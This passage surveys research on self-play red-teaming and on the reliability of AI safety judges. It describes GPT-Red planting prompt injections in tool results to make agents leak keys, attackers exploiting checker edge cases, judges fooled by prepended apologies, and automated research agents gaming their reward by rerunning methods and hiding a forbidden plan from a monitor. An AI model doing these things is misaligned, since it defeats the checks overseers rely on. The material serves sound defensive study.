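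*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) shares one base model between attacker and defender but gives each its own adapter. It also tried having the model judge itself, but the rollouts became unstable, with attackers copying their seeds or leaking parts of their instructions. The final system therefore uses a separate model as the judge.

### Training the judge as well

All of these systems keep the judge fixed, so any faults it has stay in the reward throughout training. TriPlay-RL, by Tan and colleagues, trains the judge too. It starts attacker, defender and judge as three copies of the same Qwen3 model and updates them in turn. People supply only 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, which the system combines with nine kinds of disguise to make 1,800 starting points. A separate model checks that each attack keeps the meaning of its original prompt, and the attacker earns rewards for succeeding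 against several models, not just the defender it trains with.

The defender's reward has three levels:

- −1 for an unsafe reply
- 0 for a bare refusal
- 1 for a reply that is safe and helpful

This reverses the preference in Self-RedTeam's second row. The defender now does best by writing the burglary scene without the method, and a bare refusal ranks second, above a harmful reply. The judge has to tell these three kinds of reply apart. It learns from prompts and replies from the other two roles, labeled by a panel of expert models. Several safety models vote on whether each reply is safe, and then other models label it as helpful or unhelpful.

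The attacker and defender both improved. With the 14-billion-parameter models, the attacker's success rate against an untrained Qwen3-8B rose from 21.8% to 67.8%. The defender's failure rate fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, while its scores on mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following stayed within about a point of the original model's. These tests don't include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the starting prompts were all harmful, so the results don't show whether the defender refuses more than it should.

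The judge's accuracy on the three-way task rose by different amounts depending on its size.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 97.0% | 98.2% |

The internal test set had 3,000 replies, all from Qwen3-8B. Tan and colleagues kept only replies that two labelling methods agreed on, which probably removed many of the hard cases. Even so, the smallest judge was still wrong 44% of the time after training, and the largest had little room to improve. The jump between the 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models is surprisingly large, and Tan and colleagues do not explain it. They also do not compare the full system with one whose judge stays fixed, so it is hard to know whether training the judge made the defender safer.

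They warn that errors in the judge may grow over repeated rounds. Votes from expert models provide an outside reference, but if those models share a blind spot, the judge will learn it and reward the attacker and defender accordingly.

### Self-play at OpenAI

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is a much larger version of the same idea. Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much compute as OpenAI had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. They call it the largest safety training run ever documented. Its main subject is prompt injection, the kind of hidden-instruction attack that Rai's detector looks for, here aimed at AI agents that read web pages, emails and files. Each round has seven steps:

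1. Choose a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. Choose where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call, and what it should achieve, such as getting the defender to reveal a key.
3. Let the attacker work. It can try drafts on the defender and see what happens before submitting a final version.
4. Check that the attack and the task are valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
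5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from there.
6. Reward the attacker if the attack succeeds, and the defender for completing its original task.
7. Update both models.

The defender's reward discourages over-refusal because an agent that abandoned its work whenever it met a suspicious email would resist every injection but fail its tasks. This doesn't require special harmless examples that look like attacks.

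Validity matters because the attacker could otherwise win by changing things that no real attacker controls. GPT-Red is allowed to edit only one tool result or a few unprivileged files. Code and judge models then reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by being too long or in the wrong format.

Where possible, code also decides who won. In one kind of task, the defender must never reveal a secret number, and a program can search the reply for that number. This avoids the vagueness of a judge model, but programs can also make mistakes. One defender was instructed not to use emojis or symbols, and an attacker beat it by asking for an answer in Chinese, because the checking program treated Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited such edge cases.

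Because no program can decide how harmful a reply to a jailbreak is, a judge uses a rubric to measure how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. Wallace and colleagues added two filters against reward hacking. One rejects attacks in which the attacker supplies the forbidden content and asks only for a superficial change, such as a translation, since the reply would give the user no new information. The other rejects attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation with a user.

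In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts on the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest. This is better evidence for training the attacker than the finished product's results, because many things changed at once in that product.

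OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. It had trained its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. For testing, OpenAI withheld several kinds of material from training, including one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the withheld set. It resisted 95.9% of a class of direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had trained without strong automated attackers. With one grading error corrected by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from a 2025 public competition.

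In another exercise, GPT-Red itself attacked a series of OpenAI models in the competition's scenarios. Its success rate fell with each generation of model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. That is a strong result, especially since the attacker could test its drafts and the defender had none of the extra protections of a finished product. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained further against GPT-5.6 might well do better, as the trained attacker did in SEAS.

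The results are also stronger evidence about prompt injection than about requests like the burglary example. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that span several turns.

### Automating the design of the training

In every loop so far, people chose the rewards, the data and the training method, and the models adapted within those limits. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic project that gave much of this design work to a model. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception, in small open models. The agents used benchmark scores to decide what to try next, and no attacker model learned from the defender.

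Five agents work on each failure in parallel. An agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method and the data for it. A monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies answers from a stronger model. The approved program trains the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scores the result. For each benchmark, the score is

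(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

so a model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The evaluator multiplies the results for the three to five benchmarks and takes the corresponding root (the geometric mean). A method that leaves any one benchmark unimproved therefore scores zero overall. The evaluator also rejects methods that clearly damage general ability.

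For jailbreaks, the agents worked on Phi-4-mini and saw scores from HarmBench and two parts of JailbreakBench. Chen and colleagues withheld another test, StrongReject, and also withheld a test for each of the other failures. The leading method beat the untrained model on the withheld test in all ten cases. In a separate experiment where the agents could see only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

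Chen and colleagues used the withheld tests to choose which leading methods to examine further, so those tests were no longer fully independent for the chosen methods. They then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns. The chosen methods did better than no training in almost every comparison and remained effective on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

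The check on general ability was fairly loose. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures, including jailbreaks. These drops passed the check because, with 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only falls of at least roughly 11 to 13 points.

In a further experiment, closer to the work of an AI company, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset had around 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public sources. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues rejected attempts that increased over-refusal or made the model more aware of being tested. But Sonnet 5 was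 optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% does not come from a withheld test, unlike the figures for the small models.

The agents sometimes tried to game their reward. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or hid a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

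## Judge errors on style and unfamiliar attacks

A judge with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the attacks it reports. Suppose 2% of a student's replies are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless replies. It would sort 10,000 replies as follows.

| | Marked harmful | Marked harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
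| Truly harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, is 180/670, or about 27%. A developer who stored all 670 flagged replies as successful attacks would mislabel 490 of them.

These error rates are realistic. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a GPT-4 judge with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies. The judge agreed with the experts 92% of the time, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless replies and missed 13.2% of the harmful ones. Those percentages fit a set of 38 harmful and 62 harmless replies, in which 33 of the 36 replies the judge flagged were harmful, a precision of 92%. If only 2% of the replies were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 27%. The 4.8% rests on only three mistakes, so the true rate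 could be quite different.

The judge's precision therefore falls as the student becomes safer, even if the judge stays the same. In a training loop, the attacks labeled successful near the end are the most likely to be mislabeled.

Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. If the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless reply, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker that keeps trying until the judge reports a success will therefore often get one, even against a student that never gives a harmful reply.

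### What the errors teach the student

Suppose the student answers the disguised burglary request by writing the scene without the method, and the judge wrongly flags the scene. The developer stores the prompt with a refusal as the target answer, and may also mark the student's harmless reply as one to avoid. Mistakes like this all favour refusal, so collecting more data does not cancel them out.

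When the judge misses harm, a reply that explains the break-in enters the data as a good answer, and the student learns to imitate it. In the table above, only 20 of the 9,330 replies marked harmless are harmful. If half of all replies were harmful, the same judge would miss 500, almost 10% of the replies it marked harmless. Missed harm is therefore a bigger problem early in training, when the student still fails often.

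When the verdict serves as a reward, it also matters whether a model can learn to trigger the judge's mistakes. For random mistakes, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the learning signal is proportional to

J = 1 − false-positive rate − miss rate

In the example, a harmful reply earns the attacker a reward 90% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time, so J is 0.85. If J were zero, the reward would provide no signal, and if J were negative, the model would learn the reverse of what the developer wanted. Because J is well above zero here, a judge with 27% precision can still provide a useful reward, as long as its mistakes are random.

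Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors, mostly in mathematics and code. Random errors mostly slowed learning. One Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger did far more damage. In one experiment, a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a correct checker. Developers cannot tell from a judge's overall error rate which kind of mistake it makes. A bias towards a certain style is dangerous because models learn style easily.

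### Apologies, order and length

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested eleven judges from five model families, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Its dataset had 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child abuse. For each pair, three people labelled which reply was safer. The judges agreed with the majority label only 62% to 71% of the time.

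In the first test of style, each judge compared a reply with a copy that differed only in presentation, so the correct answer was always a tie. One version added an apology and a refusal to the start of the copy. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured bias as the share of comparisons the altered copy won minus the share it lost. The bias reached 98% for GPT-4 Turbo and 83% for GPT-4o. These judges usually considered a reply safer because it began with an apology, even when the same harmful content followed. Command R Plus had almost no bias, and the smaller Command R preferred the reply without the apology.

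The second, more realistic test paired replies from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. The 98% figure therefore applies to nearly identical replies, which give the judge little else to compare. The order of the two replies mattered more here, shifting the win rate by up to 29 points. This is a concern for systems like AdvGame, whose judge compares replies in pairs, but a developer can reduce the problem by presenting each pair in both orders.

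Extra length had little effect. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model lengthen replies without changing their meaning, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. In the test with near-identical copies, several judges preferred the shorter version. Earlier studies found a preference for long replies, but their longer replies often contained more information.

Panels of judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The best panel combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because the last two favoured opposite positions in a pair. Its majority vote was much less biased than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose this panel using results from the same tests, so it might do less well on new data. They also found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less biased,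 so a developer has to check both agreement and bias.

Judges that grade one reply at a time can have the same weakness. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, put a refusal sentence in front of harmful replies that each judge had correctly flagged. Three small general-purpose models, prompted to act as judges, changed 39% to 88% of their verdicts to harmless. A dedicated classifier from HarmBench changed only 0.4%. If such replies entered the training data as refusals, the student could learn to apologise and then comply.

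### Unfamiliar attacks, models and topics

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of replies, but attacks can produce replies unlike any in that set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examined how judges perform on such replies. The study used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to attack four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B.

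The simplest of the five attacks sampled many replies to the plain request. The second used a model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and the third, GCG, added an optimised string of characters to it. The fourth was a version of GCG guided by a judge's score. The fifth, Best-of-N, made many attempts with small random changes and kept the reply that a judge rated most harmful. The last two can exploit a judge's mistakes because they use its scores to choose what to try or keep.

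People labelled 6,642 of the resulting replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired others to label the rest. The labels measured willingness to comply, so a reply that gave harmful instructions counted as harmful even if the instructions would not work.

The team then tested four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) on 2,746 of the replies. Half were harmful and half harmless, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better, reported as 57% in one place in the paper and 53% in another.

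Judge accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% from the larger Gemma. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average. Accuracy also varied between subjects, and even more between individual requests.

Moving the threshold for a harmful verdict would not have solved the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found that JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Averaging the four judges' scores did not help much either. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed and were usually wrong, as Kohli's panel sometimes was on language tasks.

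### A test made of difficult cases

The claim that judges are close to random needs a large qualification, because people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongReject, had already scored above 0.5 for harm. Schwinn and colleagues filtered the replies to save labelling effort, since most attempts fail and Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 per request. This filter removed the easy harmless replies, such as plain refusals. StrongReject had already misjudged every harmless reply left in the test, and other judges may well make similar mistakes.

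A judge can therefore do badly on this test and still be right about most replies. If 90% of a student's replies were refusals that the judge recognised, and the judge guessed on the rest, it would be right 95% of the time.

For anyone building training data, the error rate among the selected replies is a more direct warning than the coin-flip result, because a pipeline using StrongReject would store those replies as successful attacks. The paper describes 78% of them as harmful and 22% as harmless, but its counts show the reverse, with 1,437 harmful replies (21.6%) and 5,205 harmless ones (78.4%). The paper also reports that low harm scores were more common than high ones, which fits the counts. Nearly four in five of StrongReject's "successes" were therefore mistakes by the human labels, which is close to the opening example.

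Gao tested the HarmBench classifier on 596 human-labelled replies without this kind of preselection, and it classified 90% of them correctly. It caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. The replies came from the set that HarmBench's developers had built to validate the classifier, so the test somewhat favoured it.

The base-rate problem applies to this result too. About 270 of the 596 replies were harmful, which implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If only 2% of replies were harmful, its precision would be about 11%. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to from their headline accuracies.

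### Correcting the attack success rate

Schwinn and colleagues suggest correcting a reported attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. If the reported rate is 60% and half of the replies the judge flagged are harmful, the corrected rate is 30%. In one of their comparisons, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack before this correction and the weakest after it.

The correction does not account for missed harm. For the share of individual replies that are harmful, the full formula is

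true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

where recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches. In the opening example, the judge flags 6.7% of replies. Multiplying by precision gives 1.8%, and dividing by a recall of 0.9 gives the true 2%. The difference is much larger for the three prompted judges in Gao's study. Their precision was 81% to 94%, but they caught only 6% to 65% of harmful replies, so multiplying by precision alone would make rates that were already too low even lower. Gao did not tune their prompts, which may explain some of the missed harm.

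Schwinn and colleagues could not estimate recall, because nobody labelled the replies that StrongReject had classified as harmless. A developer who wants to correct for both false positives and false negatives has to label a sample of the replies judged harmful and a sample of those judged harmless, ideally for each combination of attack and student, since a judge's error rates vary with the attack and the student.

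Another of their remedies is to count an attack as successful only after collecting several flagged replies to the same request. This makes the test more reliable, because it is more likely that at least one of the replies is truly harmful. It is less useful for training data, because the developer still does not know which reply is harmful.

The team also released two datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain comes from selecting requests by the judges' results, and a student could still fail on the requests left out. JudgeStressTest collects 971 replies that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly, to help build better judges.

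### How the choice of judge can reverse a ranking

Even a judge that makes many mistakes could rank models correctly if it made the same mistakes for all of them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why this can fail. The expected attack success rate is

cα + f(1 − α)

where α is the true rate, c is the share of harmful replies the judge catches, and f is its false-positive rate. In their example, two systems each give harmful replies half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of harm with 16% false positives on the first system, and 90% with 30% false positives on the second.

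Real results can differ even more. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a ChatGPT model judged the attack, the rates were 64% and 36%, which made Sonnet look safer instead of Haiku. At least one judge ranked the models wrongly, but we can't tell which from these figures.

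The same problem can affect a comparison of one student before and after training. Suppose 40% of its replies are harmful both times, but training has taught it to apologise first. If the judge now catches 45% of harmful replies instead of 90%, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones both times, the measured rate of harm falls from 39% to 21% even though the true rate hasn't changed.

Rewording the judge's instructions can change how models rank on safety. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The judge then labelled replies from six models to 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. Whether GLM-5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 also depended on the version.

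But DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under all twelve versions, and MiniMax M2 was the safest or tied for safest. The effect also depended strongly on the subject. Rates for copyright requests moved by up to 39.6 points, while those for harassment did not change. Zhang had no human labels and so could not identify the best wording.

Rankings can also stay nearly the same when the judge is replaced. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares the rankings from two unrelated guard models, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B and Llama Guard 4, and reports a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means identical order. Judge errors probably don't reverse large differences between models, but small differences need checking with a second judge or, better, some human labels.

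### Judges that hold up better

Judges can do much better when they break the decision into parts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two human-labelled datasets of 400 and 330 replies. Five of the judges need a general language model, and all five used the same one, so the differences between them came mainly from their methods.

JADES did best on both datasets, with accuracy of 92.3% on the first and 95.2% on the second, and false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. It divides a harmful request into smaller questions, finds the parts of the reply that answer each one, scores those answers and combines the scores. A version of StrongReject came second, with accuracy of 89.5% and 93.0%. It first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. The HarmBench classifier was 88.3% accurate on the first dataset. JailbreakBench's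 judge, which gives one overall verdict, did worse. On the second dataset, only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were successful attacks.

JADES's lead is more convincing on the second dataset, which came from the developers of a rival judge, than on the first, which came from its own developers. The second dataset also contained no refusals, so JADES did not get its high score there from easy cases. With the same error rates, though, its precision would be only about a third if 2% of replies were harmful. StrongReject's good result here is likewise consistent with its many mistakes in Schwinn and colleagues' data, where harmful replies were rare among a huge number of attempts. The two studies also used different versions of StrongReject.

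A judge is still sensitive to the wording of its instructions when it assesses each claim in a reply separately. Half of Zhang's versions told the judge to do this, and their results varied with the wording about as much as those of the versions that asked for one overall assessment.

JADES also often misjudges answers that sound harmful but are deliberately wrong. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 answers in which models deliberately gave false information instead of refusing. StrongReject flagged 95.5% of them as successful attacks, JADES flagged 79.2%, and Wu and colleagues' judge, SEAV, flagged 42.2%. SEAV splits an answer into steps, checks each one using web search, and then checks whether the steps are in a workable order.

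Whether the other judges were wrong depends on what the label is for. SEAV tests whether an answer would help someone cause harm. Schwinn and colleagues counted willingness to comply, even if the instructions would fail. Their definition is often more useful for training a student to refuse, since a student that gives a burglar bad advice has still failed to refuse. Wu and colleagues present SEAV as an addition to tests of refusal. They did not check separately that each of the 154 answers was false.

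A clear definition can also help people agree. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge used by the industry group MLCommons. The judge checks for a refusal, decodes any disguised text, and then gives the reply two scores, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. A fixed rule turns the two scores into a verdict. The team used 859 human-labelled replies to choose and adjust the judge. Nine people labelled the first 40, and one person labelled the rest. The nine agreed closely on the final verdict (0.88) but less on the two scores (0.54 and 0.63), partly because different scores can lead to the same verdict.

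Maple and colleagues still found that language-model judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe. Three of the eight models the team tested appeared safer under attack than without it, and the team lists the judge's behaviour as one possible reason. They left one of their twelve attacks out of the results because of a limitation in the judge.

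## Judges related to the teacher or reused for the final test

Some judge errors systematically favour the student being tested. This can happen when the judge is related to the teacher whose answers the student was trained on, or when the same judge helps choose the training data and later scores the finished student. The score can then improve without the student becoming safer.

### Preference leakage

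Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges that favour students trained on data from a related model. They count a teacher and a judge as related if:

- they are the same model
- one inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs
- they belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team trained separate copies of two students, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. Both students were versions without instruction training, so they were less likely to have already picked up another model's style. The three teachers then judged the students' replies by comparing them in pairs.

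Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i, and let A(i, j) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The leakage score for two models is

½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i, j)) / A(i, j) + (W(j, j) − A(j, i)) / A(j, i)]

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's data beat the one trained on Gemini's data 55.1% of the time with GPT-4o as judge, but only 36.8% with Gemini as judge. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% of the time with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o as judge, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

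The score measures how far two judges disagree in favour of their own students, but not which judge is responsible. On 100 questions that people also judged, Gemini appeared the most biased of the three judges and Llama the least. The leakage scores are consistent with this. Averaged over two benchmarks, the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6% with the Mistral students and 27.9% with the Qwen students, while the pair of GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero with both.

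Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between teacher and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relationship | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
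| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

For the inheritance rows, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers was the teacher for a new Mistral student. The judge wrote none of the new student's data, yet most of the bias remained.

The 2.8% in the last row still involves related models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so each judge had a student whose teacher came from its own family. These older judges were also weaker, which could lower the score by itself. Two judges that guessed at random would give every student a win rate of 50% and have a leakage score of zero.

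The bias seems to come largely from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' replies, but a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written a reply 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the replies to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage also rose with the share of the teacher's data in the training mix, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

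### Favouritism or better answers

A judge may also prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for others' mixes bias with real differences in quality, and uses separate "gold" judgments of quality to tell them apart.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare answers from all four, with no judge scoring its own answers. Each family got more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and controlling for human verdicts did not reduce the effect. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. A simpler measure had suggested that Qwen favoured its family by 16 points and Yi not at all, because it did not account for Qwen's answers being popular with every judge and Yi's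 with none.

Familiarity may explain much of this bias. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and accounting for that reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Hiding the model's name therefore does little, and removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. But not every judge has this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too generously, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too harshly.

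### Does this apply to safety labels?

All of these studies measured the general quality of answers, so applying their findings to safety labels is an inference. The bias could be smaller or larger for safety labels. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and more on subjective ones. Safety judgments include both kinds, from the fairly definite question of whether a reply contains a method for breaking into a house to the more subjective one of whether a partial answer is acceptable. The tests with added apologies showed that safety judges also respond to style, which could increase the bias.

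The direct evidence is thin and does not show that judges strongly favour related models. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, compared the failure rates that three judges gave to models from their own and other families, and found no strong pattern of leniency towards related models. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model judge replies from models acting as mental health counsellors. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of GPT-3.5's replies and 61.9% of Gemini 2.5's, which was higher than their agreement on unrelated models. It should have been lower if each judge had been lenient only towards related models. But agreement was so low throughout that at least one judge must have been unreliable.

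*MUSE* (2026) used a GPT attacker and a GPT judge, and checked the judge against WildGuard, which is based on a Mistral model. The two judges agreed on 98.3% of single-turn replies but only 62.1% of replies in longer conversations. The drop could come from the GPT judge's relation to the attacker, but longer conversations are also harder to judge, and WildGuard was given the plain harmful goal instead of the attacker's wording.

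None of these three studies trained a student on the judge's data and then measured whether the judge favoured it on safety. Until someone runs that experiment, a judge related to the teacher is a reason for caution, as in Yang and colleagues' comparison of four teachers. The relationship matters less when the result goes against the suspected bias. In the multilingual distillation study, GPT-4o judged students taught by o1-mini, and the students still came out less safe. Favouritism could not have caused that result, though it could have hidden some of the harm.

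### Different families still make the same mistakes

Choosing a judge from another family avoids the closest relationships, but models from different companies can still be very similar. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

where c is the probability that two models choose the same answer, and e is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time if they were independent. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42.

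Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since good models resemble good judges. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

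Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

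Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more mistakes, even after accounting for whether the models had the same developer or architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. Replacing a judge with a stronger one from another company may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more similar to other models' errors.

Kohli's 2026 study of judge panels found little benefit from mixing model families. Judges' errors were only slightly more correlated within a family (about 0.44) than between families (0.39). The three most similar pairs were all from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar at 0.60. A panel of only the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.9 independent votes, fewer than the original panel of nine was worth. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

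### How little a vote of three gains

By Kohli's formula, three judges with an average error correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. A simple model illustrates how this could affect labels. Suppose each judge mislabels 20% of examples. On a random 39.1% of examples, the judges share one verdict, which is wrong 20% of the time, and on the rest they err independently. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.391.

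| Judges voting | Wrong labels if errors are independent | Wrong labels if errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 9.0% |

A vote of three independent judges would remove almost half of the errors, while the correlated judges remove less than a third. The gain is even smaller in another common model, the beta-binomial, in which some examples are harder than others for every judge. With the same correlation, that model leaves 17.4% of the labels wrong after a vote of three.

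Shared errors do even more damage to filters that keep only unanimous verdicts. In the simple model, about 12% of the labels that pass such a filter are wrong, compared with 1.5% if the judges were independent. The model's correlation comes from language questions, so the error rate for safety labels could be higher or lower.

### Scoring the student with its training judge

A student can learn to exploit its training judge's mistakes, and a final test that uses the same judge will not detect this. For example, a guard model that overlooks break-in instructions in a character's dialogue will count replies containing them as safe in both training and the final test.

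This kind of reuse happens easily because the tools are often released together. The research institute Ai2 released the WildJailbreak prompts, the WildGuard judge and a safety evaluation suite in one toolkit. Liu and colleagues used all three for Self-RedTeam, their self-play system. Ai2 also uses WildGuard to score its own models' replies on several safety tests, as described in *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025).

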